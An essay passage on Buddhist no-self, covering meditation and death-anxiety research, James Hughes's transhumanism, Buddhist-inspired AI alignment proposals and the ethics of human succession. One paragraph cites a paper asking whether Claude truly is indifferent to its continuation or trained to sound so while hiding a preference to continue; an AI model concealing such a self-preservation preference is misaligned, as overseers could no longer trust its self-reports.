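Because participants were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to think the meditation caused these differences. Other evidence is only correlational. In the seven experiments of *Being present in the face of existential threat*, people who were naturally more mindful reacted less defensively to reminders of death, but they may also differ from other people in many other ways.

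None of this is good evidence for no-self. On Tsongkhapa's view, a beginner cannot lose the innate sense of self in one session. If a short meditation session helps people, it probably does so by changing how they pay attention to an unpleasant thought. That fits Davis's reading of the early discourses, in which the Buddha relies more on mindfulness than on a theory of persons.

The background theory may also be less solid than these results suggest. The Mind and Life Institute's *Self compassion and the need of self preservation* reports a series of studies that failed to consistently replicate the theory's basic effect, that reminders of death make people defensive. If that effect is unreliable, it is hard to know what meditation is reducing.

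Meditation may even make people think more highly of themselves. In *Mind-Body Practices and the Self* (2018), Gebauer and colleagues followed 93 yoga students for fifteen weeks and 162 meditators for four. They tested the common belief that these practices quiet the ego against a rival principle, that any skill people practise becomes central to how they see themselves and that people tend to overrate themselves on whatever is central. As the rival principle predicts, both yoga and meditation increased self-enhancement, the tendency to hold an inflated view of oneself, and this partly explained why people felt better afterwards. *Mind-Body Practices and Self-Enhancement* reports preregistered replications with 97 yoga students and 300 university students that supported the original conclusion, although other researchers have found signs that such practices can quiet the ego.

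These were mostly people taking classes, and thinking well of oneself differs from believing in a lasting self. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Yoga and Meditation May Enhance, Not Diminish, Our Sense of Self*, Gebauer granted that people from Buddhist cultures might practise differently, but thought this was unlikely to change the result. If he is right, some monastics, who train for years in arguing that there is no self, may also take pride in their skill at it.

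### Thousands of hours of practice

The neuroscientist Yair Dor-Ziderman and his colleagues have studied people with far more experience. They use magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. Volunteers see a word that is either related to death or merely unpleasant. Below it, a face appears several times, either their own or a stranger's, followed by a blend of the two. The brain normally responds to such a change within about a third of a second. In volunteers from the general population, the researchers detected this response for every combination of word and face except people's own faces under a word about death. The researchers interpret this as an automatic form of denial, an assumption that death concerns other people.

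*Training the embodied self in its impermanence* (2025) repeated the task with 38 people who practised insight meditation, with the prediction registered in advance. The meditators' brains responded to the change even when their own faces appeared under a word about death, which the researchers take as a sign of acceptance. The 38 came from a group of 46 meditators in an earlier study, *Suspending the Embodied Self in Meditation Attenuates Beta Oscillations*. In that study, Trautwein, Schweitzer and colleagues asked the group to weaken their sense of being a self in a body during a brain scan. Bownds (2026) puts the group's average lifetime practice at about 3,800 hours. These meditators are much closer than the monastics in Nichols's study to the people who, on Tsongkhapa's view, might have weakened the innate sense of self.

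The result suggests that this reaction to death is not fixed. But the researchers did not assign participants to do the 3,800 hours of meditation, so people already at ease with death may have been more willing to keep up a practice that involves dissolving the self.

It is also unclear how much the brain response has to do with fear. Dor-Ziderman, David and Berkovich-Ohana (*Intact neurophysiological markers of death denial in long-term ayahuasca users*, 2025) gave the same task to fifty people who had taken ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew from the Amazon, in an average of 58 ceremonies. The researchers expected these people to resemble the meditators, but their brains showed the same pattern of denial as the general population. Yet the ayahuasca users reported less fear of death than either of the other groups, and the strength of their denial pattern was unrelated to how much fear they reported.

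This study used the same scale as Nichols and colleagues, but with "yes" and "no" answers instead of numbers from 1 to 7, so respondents could not read it backwards. Giving this version to the monastics at Byalkuppe and Mundgod would be a fairly quick way to check whether the 5.74 was real or came from misreading the scale.

*Understanding the brain mechanisms of death-denial for fostering mindfulness-based existential resilience*, a summary of the same research, reports that people who had never meditated also lost the denial pattern during Covid-19, which the researchers attribute to prolonged terror. This is a further reason for caution, because the absence of the pattern may reflect either acceptance of death or months of fear.

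### What makes meditators calm?

The same summary reports that the researchers interviewed the meditators about what it was like when their sense of self dissolved in the laboratory. Those whose experiences were more pleasant showed more acceptance of death, but the depth of the experience made no difference. If people accepted death because they had seen that there was no self, we would expect deeper experiences to help more. The result suggests instead that finding the loss of self pleasant is what helps, though with only 38 people the study could easily have missed an effect of depth.

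*Embracing change*, also a study of ayahuasca users, suggests that accepting impermanence may also affect how people respond to death. The users responded to death differently from other people, and this difference was associated with greater acceptance of impermanence. Buddhists teach both impermanence and no-self, but someone can accept that everything is impermanent without having a view about persons. This evidence is again correlational, since people chose whether to take ayahuasca.

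Some meditators are calm because they do not expect death to be the end. Mattiussi and Tressoldi's 2026 paper, *Advanced Meditators’ Meaning, Sense, and Emotions Related to the End of Life*, reports on interviews with 45 long-term meditators. The largest group, 40 per cent, believed that consciousness continues after the body dies, often because of experiences in meditation. Only 6.7 per cent thought that consciousness stops, compared with 23 per cent of the general population. Meditators who have felt their own awareness outlast the body have arguably strengthened their belief in a self. A further 28.9 per cent saw death as a natural process to accept without fear or attachment, which is closer to the attitude that the no-self doctrine is meant to encourage.

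Puvia and colleagues compared 24 long-term practitioners of Sufism, the mystical tradition of Islam, with 31 people in northern Iran who did not meditate. The Sufis had practised for almost sixteen years on average. Sufis contemplate death regularly and call it the "wedding night", because they expect it to unite them with God. After a reminder of death, the Sufis reported less anxiety than the non-meditators, and thoughts of death came to mind more easily for the Sufis. The non-meditators, but not the Sufis, came to view other people more favourably relative to themselves, which the researchers interpret as a defence against the thought of death.

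The researchers measured anxiety only after the reminder, so the Sufis may have been calmer to begin with. But their pattern is very like the one Buddhists hope for, even though they looked forward to meeting God. If long practice has this effect, people may benefit from it without believing in no-self. To find out whether the doctrine adds anything, researchers would have to compare meditators who believe in a soul with meditators who don't, matching them for length of practice and how often they have thought about death.

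## What have James Hughes and other Buddhist transhumanists concluded about posthumans and machines?

The people in those studies were thinking about ordinary deaths. James Hughes, an American sociologist and former Buddhist monk, has asked what no-self implies for people who might one day rebuild their brains or copy their minds into computers. As a transhumanist, he thinks people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and brain. He is executive director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a non-profit.

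Buddhistdoor Global's *The Techno-Optimist* describes how Hughes came to combine these interests. In 1983 he went to Sri Lanka to join a Buddhist land-reform movement, and civil war broke out five days after he arrived. He ordained temporarily as a monk at his hosts' invitation, but the monks' political role in the conflict disillusioned him. He wrote critical papers about it and left the day before the authorities were due to arrest him. Later, in Japan, he noticed that people tolerated abortion but were still arguing about brain death. Both issues seemed to him to be about whether a self is present.

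Hughes led the Cyborg Buddha project with two members of IEET's board, one of them a Zen priest. The project promoted discussion of how brain technologies would affect happiness, spirituality, moral behaviour and meditation. Hughes has also been writing a book called *Cyborg Buddha*. He told the podcast Future Thinkers that he began it after an earlier book led him to ask how people might alter their own brains and how society might regulate this.

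Few transhumanists are Buddhists. *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (Hughes 2007) reports surveys of the World Transhumanist Association that more than 1,100 members answered in 2004 and 2005. Of these, 2 per cent called themselves Buddhist and 62 per cent were secular or atheist. Buddhist transhumanism is therefore the work of a few writers, and it is poor evidence of what most Buddhists would think about posthumans (descendants so altered that they no longer count as human).

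### The pattern that is supposed to survive

In the same surveys, 78 per cent of members said they would consider uploading their minds to computers if that were the only way to continue as a conscious person. Hughes (2013) argues in *Transhumanism and Personal Identity* that most transhumanists have not thought hard enough about who would continue.

Hughes traces the problem to a conflict between the views of John Locke and David Hume. Locke thought memory makes someone the same person over time, which allowed him to hold people responsible for past actions without relying on an immaterial soul. Fifty years later, Hume could find only a bundle of constantly changing perceptions, and he thought memory creates the illusion of a continuing self. Liberal societies adopted Locke's view, because rights, contracts and votes seem to need lasting individuals with interests of their own. Hume did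 not pursue the political consequences of his view, but Hughes thinks it could have been used to justify a benevolent despot, who might claim to know the collective good better than people confused about the self knew their own good.

Hughes believes neuroscience has since vindicated Hume. He cites split-brain patients, whose hemispheres pursued contradictory goals, and Daniel Kahneman's finding that people's memories of their lives bear little relation to what they experienced at the time. This is good evidence against a unified, rational self, but weaker evidence against lasting persons, since a confused and divided person might still be the same person next year.

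According to Hughes, most transhumanists side with Locke. The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds that a person is a pattern of memories and other mental traits. On his view, a person whose pattern was transferred to a computer would survive if the resulting mind remembered the transfer and identified with the earlier person. Max More, who wrote his doctoral thesis on Parfit, gives values the role that others give to memory. He thinks someone survives a radical change if the result fulfils the values he held before. Someone who values transforming himself can therefore change a great deal and remain the same person, but More accepts that people without strong values would lose their identity. Mark Walker recommends adding neurons slowly, because adding too many at once might end the patient's existence.

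Hughes's case against these views draws on the philosopher Susan Schneider. Transhumanists want to be able to change memories, values and everything else in the pattern, so it is unclear what has to stay the same. They also expect that engineers could make several copies of one person. Each copy would feel that it was the original, but if they were all the same person as the original, they would also have to be the same person as one another. Schneider suggested that people who think they are patterns and want to transform those patterns radically are in effect expressing a wish to die. Hughes told Richard Eskow in an interview for Tricycle that the solution is to accept no-self and think of a person as a process.

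No-self answers the charge that upgrading is suicide, because there was never a self for the upgrade to destroy. But it leaves open Schneider's other question of why anyone should choose an enhancement if it will not improve who they are. Hughes would have to say that it benefits whoever comes later, and then explain why people should spend the money on their own successors rather than on strangers.

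Kurzweil could also reply without accepting no-self. Parfit had already argued that a person who divides is neither of the resulting people but loses almost nothing that matters. A patternist could likewise admit that copies are not the original and still say that being copied is about as good as surviving. Hughes does not consider this reply. He quotes a list of theories, which Schneider took from Kurzweil, that groups Parfit with the Buddha as thinking that nobody survives because there are no persons, although Parfit thought that persons exist. Walker's advice to go slowly also makes more sense in Parfit's terms, because gradual change would preserve psychological continuity even if few direct connections to the original person remained.

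### From persons to society

Hughes predicts that longer lives and altered minds will push liberal democracies towards moral, legal and political systems that do not assume personal identity. He says he cannot tell what these systems would look like, and finds it hard to see what "liberty, equality and fraternity" would mean without the "convenient fiction" of autonomous individuals.

Hughes describes a possible society that knows the self is a fiction but keeps the fiction because everyone is better off. He compares this with punishing criminals, which might still be useful even if neuroscience showed that nobody freely chooses to commit a crime. Other societies might use brain technology to make personalities rigid, or replace individual identity with a collective one, like the Borg in *Star Trek*. People might change without being forced to. They might suppress the brain's sense of where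 the body is because the resulting feeling of boundlessness is pleasant, or share memories to feel close. Hughes asked Eskow whether his wife would become him if she could remember his life as well as he could.

Siderits's account of useful conventions suggests that societies would keep the fiction of a self as long as it worked. If there is no self, there was none when people wrote today's laws, and those laws work. Technology could make the fiction unworkable, for example if two people shared all their memories and a court had to decide which of them had made a promise. Hughes's forecast therefore depends more on what engineers build than on whether no-self is true.

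At the end of the essay, Hughes turns from persons to humanity. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a future full of complex and intelligent structures but without any being whose welfare mattered. Hughes takes this as an example of a society that might "no longer represent the human project". He adds that the critique of identity probably applies "even more clearly" to a society than to a person. He thinks that if neither the self nor humanity is real, we have to decide whether to "collectively pretend that we do exist", and for what purpose.

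He gives almost no argument for this step, which may or may not be sound. He also leaves his own question open. He does not say that the end of humanity would be unimportant, and his comparison with criminal law suggests that a society could have good reason to keep up such a pretence. The critique does not undermine Bostrom's fear of a world in which nobody feels anything, since a person who thinks "humanity" is only a convenient label can be just as afraid of that.

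### Gods and very long lives

Hughes also argues that Buddhist cosmology makes posthumans less shocking. In *Buddhism and Our Posthuman Future* (2019), he contrasts it with the Abrahamic religions, in which God created humans with fixed capacities. In traditional Buddhism, humans routinely become gods and other superhuman beings over many lives. Buddhists also expect a future utopia on Earth in which people live for 80,000 years. Hughes sees no Buddhist objection to using medicine or spiritual techniques to live longer or gain new abilities, as long as people do not grasp at them.

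In the 2007 paper he adds that the Dalai Lama thought human consciousness could exist in a machine. He also mentions polls in which Asians were more accepting of biotechnology than people in Christian countries, and suggests that Asian metaphysics may be part of the reason. The polls only weakly support a claim about Buddhism, since most people in Asia are not Buddhists and their views on biotechnology could have many other causes.

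The cosmology is a precedent for transformation rather than replacement, because a human becomes a god through rebirth, in a causal series that continues. The idea also comes from the doctrine of rebirth, so it is of little help to people who accept no-self but expect to live only once. Buddhists also don't regard gods as the best beings to be, and Hughes uses them as a warning when he writes about robots.

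### Why Hughes wants to live longer

Hughes told Eskow that he wants to live until he is so enlightened that he no longer much cares about going on, and that this will probably take a long time. IEET quotes him as saying that longer lives give people more chance to see that there is no self living them. When Eskow asked whether it was greedy to want such a long life, Hughes replied that someone committed to serving others could serve them for another hundred years.

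This is consistent with no-self, and Śāntideva could have given the same reason. Hughes does not want to live for ever. He told Eskow that anyone who pictures himself dancing in an indestructible body at the end of the universe has not yet understood what "you" means. He calls himself an agnostic Buddhist, and doubt about rebirth makes a long life more valuable for practice. A traditional Buddhist who dies unenlightened expects to continue practising in later lives, but someone with only one life can get more time only by extending it.

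But Hughes's reasons apply equally to everyone's life, so they would not justify keeping a scarce treatment for himself. Nichols and colleagues suggested that the Tibetan monastics refused to give up the imaginary medicine because they thought they would do more good with the time than a stranger would. Hughes's reasons resemble this one, which is easy to believe about oneself. Hughes is only one man, but he has defended no-self in print for many years and, by his own account, still cares about staying alive.

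### Does a machine first need a self?

Hughes's chapter *Compassionate AI and Selfless Robots* concerns minds that engineers might create from nothing. Its main argument, as Buddhistdoor Global summarises it, is that according to Buddhist psychology, self-awareness arises only together with the illusion of a self and craving on behalf of that self, so an engineer could not build a self-aware machine that was selfless from the start. The machine would first have to learn that objects last, as children do, and then learn that their permanence is only apparent, while still being able to use the ordinary view.

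Building such a machine would mean deliberately creating a deluded and dissatisfied being. Buddhists value human birth because it offers the best chance of enlightenment, so Hughes thinks they would object to making a self-aware machine that could never get beyond the level of an animal. Making a machine that lived in torment would be worse still. He also argues against making machines too happy, because, like the gods, they would have little empathy for the suffering of others and little awareness of higher insight. IEET's *Buddhism and Robot Ethics* (2015) adds that he thinks it is wrong to create self-aware minds only to satisfy human needs. He discussed Buddhism and posthuman futures again in Closer To Truth's *James Hughes on AI Consciousness* (2025).

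On this view, people who build self-aware machines have duties towards them, but it does not follow that the machines should take our place. Hughes hopes that machines and humans will share an empathy for their common situation, which suggests he expects the two to live side by side.

The weak point is the claim that self-awareness requires craving. Buddhists developed this claim to explain living beings, and nobody knows whether it holds for machines. Even in humans, craving can be necessary only for self-awareness to arise, because an arahant such as Sāriputta no longer craves but is still aware of himself waiting for death.

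### Machines that care

Doctor is a Buddhist scholar, and his co-authors include the biologist Michael Levin. They propose making an AI less self-centred by enlarging what it cares about. Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, define three terms that apply to any agent, whether it is alive or not:

- Stress is the gap between how things are and how they would be at their best.
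- Care is concern to relieve stress.
- Intelligence is the capacity to identify stress and work towards relieving it.

They offer "stress" as a translation of *duḥkha*, the Buddhist term usually translated as "suffering". They compare agents by the largest goals each can pursue. A bacterium can manage the sugar level in its immediate surroundings. A dog probably cannot care about something that will happen a hundred miles away in two months, but humans can work for things that will happen after their deaths. On this account the self is a process whose boundary can move. Some cells, for example, are joined by channels that carry signals directly from the inside of one to the inside of the next, so a cell cannot distinguish its own injury signals from its neighbour's. Harm to a neighbour soon affects it too, and the cells cooperate because they now function as a larger self.

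Doctor and colleagues think that the bodhisattva vow, to achieve awakening for the sake of all sentient life, takes this expansion as far as it can go. A person who makes the vow gains no physical reach but now cares about every being in space and time. The researchers recommend the vow as a design principle for AI. They argue that a vow to know everything would be weaker because it includes no drive to change anything, and that a vow to subjugate everyone for one's own pleasure would be narrower than it sounds because one individual's wants are limited and predictable. They also compare the bodhisattva with Māra, who wants to prevent every being from awakening, and judge Māra less intelligent because he only wants things to stay as they are.

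Much of this follows from their definitions. Someone who takes the vow cares about more beings than before but is no better at helping them, and Doctor and colleagues accept that he will probably notice no change in himself. The comparison with Māra is also doubtful, because Māra would have to follow everyone's progress as closely as a bodhisattva does to keep them all from awakening. The researchers also say that goals cease to exist once an agent's care extends over every possible state, which makes it hard to know what a machine with unlimited care would try to do. A later paper, *Selves as Perspectives*, takes the impersonal view further and describes agents as perspectives that differ only in the objects they perceive.

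Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, also want to build Buddhist ideas into AI. They doubt that people could control a superintelligent system from outside, so they want its good behaviour to come from the way it understands the world. They recommend four principles. Mindfulness would help a system notice harmful subgoals as they form. Emptiness would lead it to treat its goals and beliefs as approximations that depend on context, and so to hold them less rigidly. Non-duality would weaken the boundary it draws between itself and others, and boundless care would give it a reason to reduce everyone's suffering.

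Prompting GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to reflect on these principles improved its score on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, particularly when the prompts combined the principles. This shows that such prompts can change what a model writes, but not that the model had acquired anything like a meditator's insight. The Tibetan monastics could also give excellent answers about no-self, yet most of them chose to keep the medicine.

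Emptiness could also loosen good commitments along with bad ones, because a system that treats all its values as provisional might treat care for humans that way too. Laukkonen and colleagues partly guard against this by listing care as a separate principle, much as Śāntideva needed a separate premise that suffering is bad. Śāntideva's argument does not support their bolder claim, made in a footnote, that an AI that understood interdependence would naturally prioritise the well-being of all agents.

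### Machines with nothing to give up

Hughes thinks that a machine would need to acquire a self before it could recognise that self as an illusion. Krašovec (2025), in *AI as a Buddhist Self-Overcoming Technique in Another Medium*, thinks it could skip this stage, and that machines may therefore be better suited to awakening than humans are. He argues that Buddhists face a paradox because they must use minds that desire and think in concepts to overcome desire and conceptual thought. In his view, all living things desire and suffer because they evaluate their surroundings. A machine might be intelligent without being alive, and would then have no desires to overcome. He thinks present AI systems already have something in common with Buddhism because, he says, language models make no truth claims and form no attachment to the data they learn from. He also cites the Japanese robot designer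 Mori, who observed that robots have no ego to overcome.

Krašovec illustrates the paradox with a Zen story. A monk named Baso is meditating to become a buddha. His teacher Nangaku starts polishing a tile and says he is making a mirror. Baso objects that nobody can make a mirror by polishing a tile, and Nangaku asks how anyone can become a buddha by sitting. Krašovec takes the tile to be a human being, who remains human however long he practises. He suggests that the change from tile to mirror might be the transition from human to machine intelligence.

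He concedes that the lack of an ego is only a necessary condition for a Buddhist machine. He also concedes that such a machine would not free humans from suffering and would lack compassion, which he calls a prime motivation for seeking awakening. This makes it hard to see why the machine's state should count as awakening. Awakening is release from craving and suffering, and something that never had either, such as Nāgasena's chariot, has nothing to be released from.

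Other writers disagree with Krašovec about whether machines lack attachment. Doctor and colleagues take *duḥkha* to mean stress, and on their definitions an AI system that learns by pursuing reward is under stress until it gets the reward. Their definition may be too broad, since it would also apply to a thermostat in a cold room. *Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes building AI systems that are indifferent to their own continuation and compares this indifference to no-self. Some outputs of Anthropic's model Claude seem to express something similar, but the paper raises the question of whether Claude is really indifferent or has been trained to sound indifferent while still having a suppressed preference for continuing. Tsongkhapa draws a similar distinction between changing what someone believes about the self and removing their innate sense of being one. *The Xeno Sutra* (2025) contrasts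 a buddha, who by definition has transparent access to his own inner complexity, with a language model, which it calls "a far more limited entity".

Krašovec comes closer than the others to treating AI as humanity's successor. He suggests that the long-term significance of human intelligence may be that it carried intelligence from biology to machines. But he does not argue that humans should disappear, and he says compassion remains relevant to all living things.

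### The charge of craving

Several critics think transhumanists want exactly what Buddhists try to stop wanting. Eskow asked Hughes whether transhumanism was just the ego trying to perpetuate itself. *What AI Has To Do With Death*, from a Buddhist newsletter, traces both the longevity movement and much of the enthusiasm for AI to the belief that death is a problem technology can solve. Ross (2019), in *Transhumanism*, presents Buddhism as an alternative response to suffering.

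Buddhistdoor Global's *To keep or not to keep mortality humanity and transhumanism* assumes rebirth and raises the worry that prolonging life would interfere with karma. An ageless android, or a program in a database, might be stuck for ever in *samsara*, the cycle of birth and death that Buddhists hope to escape. The article allows an exception if people could still practise Buddhism in their new bodies, which is the case Hughes has in mind. On the traditional view, ordinary death does not release people from *samsara* either, because the unenlightened are born again. The objection therefore depends on whether uploaded people could still meditate and gain insight, which nobody knows.

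Hughes accepts part of the criticism, since he also thinks that people who want immortality misunderstand what they are. The charge of craving is strongest against people who want to merge with machines so that they never end, but it does not apply to someone who is content to be succeeded by machines that are not him.

Another criticism is that a machine might behave compassionately without any deeper care. In *Compassion and AI*, a speaker giving a Buddhist view says this is because real care comes through cultivation and experience. This is a bigger problem for Laukkonen and colleagues if they want a system that truly cares than if they mainly want it to act well.

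In *If You See a Cyborg in the Road, Kill the Buddha*, published in IEET's own journal, Evans (2014) objects to the Cyborg Buddha project from a Zen standpoint. He complains that transhumanists treat meditation as a tool for upgrading the mind, whereas Sōtō Zen practitioners meditate without trying to gain anything. Zen students attend to their breath and posture in the present and hope to become fully human, while transhumanists are mainly interested in what people will become later.

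Evans is persuasive about Zen, but he goes too far in concluding that Buddhism as a whole is not a means of becoming anything. The Buddha's first disciples listened to him to become free, and bodhisattvas vow to become buddhas. Evans himself notes that Pure Land Buddhism, whose followers hope for rebirth in a paradise where enlightenment is easier, shares transhumanists' interest in transformation. Hughes told Eskow that Buddhist transhumanism is a kind of "Pure Land effort", an attempt to build those conditions on Earth.

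Evans's criticism works better against Krašovec, who relies on Zen. Evans quotes the Zen master Dōgen, who taught that a buddha's practice "does not seek to make a buddha". If Dōgen is right, Baso was wrong to meditate in order to become something else, and a person who hopes that machines will succeed where humans fail is making the same mistake, even if machines are better suited to the task.

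## Does the argument carry over from a person to the human species?

Hughes thought the critique of the self applies even more clearly to a society than to a person, but he barely argued for this. A better argument starts from Parfit's comparison of persons with nations, and a Buddhist debate about what makes a being human adds to it.

### Nations, clubs and humanity

Parfit took the comparison between persons and nations from Hume, who likened the soul to a republic. Parfit thinks most people are already reductionists about nations, so he uses France to explain the less familiar claim about persons.

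Parfit gives clubs as another example. A club stops meeting, and some years later a few of its members begin to hold meetings under the same name and rules. Someone might ask whether this is the old club or a new one exactly like it. If the rules do not settle the matter and the members have no view, the question has no answer, even for someone who knows everything that happened. He calls such questions empty.

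If a nation is nothing more than its citizens, it is less plausible that anyone owes duties to the nation itself, and more plausible that we should care about the people in it. Suppose we can relieve suffering in only one of two countries, and could relieve more in the one whose earlier centuries were happier. Parfit thinks few people would choose to relieve less suffering just to even out the two countries' histories.

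Much of this applies to humanity. Humanity consists of human beings, and Parfit says that mankind is not a "super-organism", which is what some followers of Hegel took nations to be. If our descendants changed slowly into something else, whether they were still humanity might be an empty question, like the one about the club. It is also hard to see how anyone could owe humanity anything beyond what they owe to present and future human beings.

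But this conclusion changes less than the one about persons. It takes away no reason most people had for being attached to humanity, because few of them ever believed in a deep further fact about it. Many people have been willing to die for their country while knowing that it is only its people, land and institutions, so reductionism about a group need not weaken attachment to it.

Some people may believe instead that each person has a hidden human essence, which posthumans would lack. The Hindus and Americans who said that a horse given all the typical features of a deer was still a horse seem to have thought this way about animals. Buddhist philosophers debated a similar idea.

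### Is there anything that makes a being human?

Vasubandhu's *Treasury of Abhidharma* sets out the doctrines of the Sarvāstivāda school in verse, and his prose commentary often criticises them. The school counted *nikāya-sabhāga*, or homogeneity of kind, among the things it held to be real. Dhammajoti's *Sarvāstivāda Abhidharma* (2015) describes it as a force, neither mental nor material, that makes sentient beings resemble one another. Its general form explains why all sentient beings are attached to themselves and live on food, while its specific forms explain what members of a narrower group have in common, such as a plane of existence, a caste, a sex or the status of a monk. Each being has its own *nikāya-sabhāga* and acquires it at birth.

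Saṃghabhadra, who defended the school against Vasubandhu, argued that past deeds alone could not explain these resemblances. Similar deeds may give two beings similar bodies, but their faculties may work differently and they may eat different food, so he thought there must be a further cause. He also denied that grass and trees have any such factor, because they do not share functions and inclinations as sentient beings do.

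Vasubandhu attacks the idea in the second chapter of the *Treasury*, with several objections:

- Rice, wheat, mangoes, iron and gold also come in kinds. If they can do so without a special factor, so can humans.
- Nobody perceives the factor, and people who have never heard of it can still tell a human being from a cow.
- The factor in one person is a different thing from the factor in another. If the two can be alike without something further to make them alike, the two people can be alike without the factors.
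- The theory resembles that of the Vaiśeṣikas, a non-Buddhist school who held that a single real universal is present in every member of a kind.

The Sarvāstivādins replied to the last objection that their factor was not one thing present in many beings, but this makes the third objection harder to answer. Saṃghabhadra could say that explanations have to stop somewhere and that the factors are simply alike, but then Vasubandhu could stop one step earlier and say that the people are simply alike. Vasubandhu concludes that "human", like "rice", refers to certain conditioned things that arise in a similar way.

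Vasubandhu often argued like this. *Sautrantika in the Abhidharmakosabhasya* (Kritzer 2003) examines nineteen opinions that Vasubandhu attributes to the Sautrāntikas, rival Buddhists with whom he usually agreed. Eleven of these opinions deny that something on the Sarvāstivāda list is separately real. For instance, the Sarvāstivādins counted the state of being an ordinary, unenlightened person as a real thing. Vasubandhu preferred to say that an ordinary person is a stream of events in which the qualities of a spiritually accomplished person have not yet arisen.

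If Vasubandhu is right, no human essence disappears when humans change into something else. But his opponents could not have used their theory to defend the species either, because they believed in a separate factor in each being, not a single, lasting Humanity. According to the verses in Korin (2010), *Abhidharmakosa Karika Study*, this factor comes partly from past deeds and exists in all three spheres of Buddhist cosmology, the highest of which is immaterial. A human reborn as a god in that highest sphere would have a god's factor instead. Both sides regarded being human as temporary, and they were arguing about what exists, not about whether there should always be humans.

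### A sword between the elements

The early Buddhists rejected an argument similar to this one: if there are ultimately no persons, and no humanity over and above them, then nothing bad happens when everyone dies.

In the *Sāmaññaphala Sutta*, King Ajātasattu tells the Buddha what he heard from six rival teachers. One of them, Pakudha Kaccāyana, taught that there are seven permanent things: earth, water, fire, air, pleasure, pain and the soul. Nothing creates them and nothing can change them. He concluded that a man who cuts off someone's head with a sharp sword takes nobody's life, because the sword only passes through the space between the seven things. The king had asked what visible good the religious life does, and he compares Pakudha's answer to describing a breadfruit when asked about a mango. In the *Sandaka Sutta*, the Buddha's attendant Ānanda includes the same doctrine among those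 that would make the religious life pointless.

One of Pakudha's seven things is a soul, so he was not teaching no-self. His things are also permanent, whereas in Buddhism the elements of a person are brief events that cause one another. A sword can stop such a causal series, even though it cannot harm something that never changes. Vasubandhu explains killing this way in the fourth chapter of the *Treasury*. Each moment of life would have ended anyway, so the killer only prevents the next one from arising, like someone putting out a lamp. An objector asks whose life has ended if there is no self. Vasubandhu answers that we call a body alive when it has its faculties and dead when it does not, a principle Dhammajoti also quotes.

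Killing is therefore as real on this account as it was before, although some later Buddhists used no-self to excuse killing in war. Parfit's reductionism does not excuse killing either. It changes what he says about the beginnings and ends of lives, but he still thinks it is wrong to kill the people in between. He thinks a person comes into existence by degrees, as an acorn becomes an oak, so an early abortion is not wrong but a very late one is seriously wrong. He also thinks someone who will never regain consciousness has already ceased to exist as a person, even if their heart still beats.

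If anything, reductionism about humanity makes a violent extinction easier to judge. On this view humanity is only its members, so we can object to the deaths of eight billion people without first working out what the loss of a species amounts to.

### Caring about humanity without caring about oneself

A man who dreads an operation next week anticipates the pain as his own, but nobody anticipates humanity's future in that way. A childless woman of ninety may hope that people will still be making music in a thousand years. Her hope is concern for others, and Śāntideva's argument against selfishness gives her no reason to abandon it.

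Some concern for humanity is partly self-concern. A novelist may want readers to exist in the year 3000 because he hopes to live on in his books. Accepting no-self might well weaken that hope, but he could still want the readers to exist for their own sake.

Śāntideva's argument carries over to favouritism towards one's own species. Vasubandhu's view makes it harder to say that a human essence makes human pain matter more than another being's equal pain. But as with selfishness, people could respond by caring more about other beings without caring less about humans.

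Many reasons for wanting humanity to survive do not depend on its identity. Parfit says that two very different groups could share his view of a war that killed everyone. Classical utilitarians would object to the enormous loss of possible happiness, since the Earth will remain habitable for at least a billion years. One of them, Henry Sidgwick, thought destroying mankind would be the greatest conceivable crime. The other group cares less about the sum of happiness than about science, the arts and progress towards a just world community, and believes the highest achievements would come in future centuries. Reductionism does not weaken either group's reason. However, both are mainly reasons to prevent an empty world, and the right successors could satisfy them.

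The case for successors does not depend on no-self either. In *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, Rueda (2022) constructs an argument from the idea that parents should have the children who can expect the best lives. If posthuman lives would be much better than human ones, the same reasoning implies that humanity should aim to produce posthumans, and human extinction might even be in the posthumans' interests. Rueda also raises three objections and thinks that a full programme of this kind would be ethically flawed. The argument depends on how good the lives would be, so a believer in immortal souls could accept or reject it as easily as a Buddhist could.

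### Eight billion successors

An example helps separate the loss of a species from the loss of its members. Suppose eight billion successors replace eight billion humans. The successors can think and feel, and they live longer, healthier lives than we do.

In the gradual version, the change takes ten generations, or about three hundred years. Parents choose small genetic changes for their children. Each generation could have children with the one before it, but the tenth could not have children with people alive today. In the sudden version, a plague kills everyone this week. Engineers have secretly prepared eight billion successors with the same genes and characters as the tenth generation, who move into the empty houses next week.

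The gradual version is a transformation, and the sudden version is a replacement. In a comment under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres, who helped design a survey on the subject, calls the gradual version phyletic extinction.

A reductionist would say that several things are the same in both versions:

- No soul or lasting self perishes, because there was none.
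- No deep fact about humanity continues in one version and ends in the other.
- Nobody alive today survives as a successor, since nobody has Relation R to her great-grandchildren or to a stranger whom engineers have made.
- Once the successors exist, their lives can go equally well.

Rueda counts a species as extinct when its last member dies, and treats barriers to interbreeding as a key sign that a new species has formed. In the gradual version, neither test identifies a last human generation, because each generation could interbreed with the ones just before and after it. As in Parfit's Combined Spectrum, we could know everything that happened without knowing where to draw the line between humans and their successors.

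The differences are mostly in what happens to people:

| | Gradual version | Sudden version |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Everyone alive today dies, at the usual ages | Everyone alive today dies this week |
| Suffering | Ordinary illness and grief | A fatal illness for everyone, and parents watching their children die |
| Consent | Parents agree to each small step, but nobody agrees to the whole change and the children cannot be asked | Nobody agrees to anything |
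| Projects | People finish their work or hand it on | Work stops, and the successors find the remains |
| Links between old and new | An unbroken line of parents, children, teachers and pupils | Only the engineers' designs and whatever people left behind |

If the people who die in the plague would have lived for another forty years on average, they lose 320 billion years of life in total. They had strong psychological connections to most of those years, so Parfit's own account of what matters in survival implies that they lose a great deal. Projects also suffer in ways that the successors cannot repair. Parfit remarks that when we have promised someone now dead that we will help his children, nobody can release us from the promise. After the plague, nobody can keep such a promise either, because the children and everyone who promised to help them are dead.

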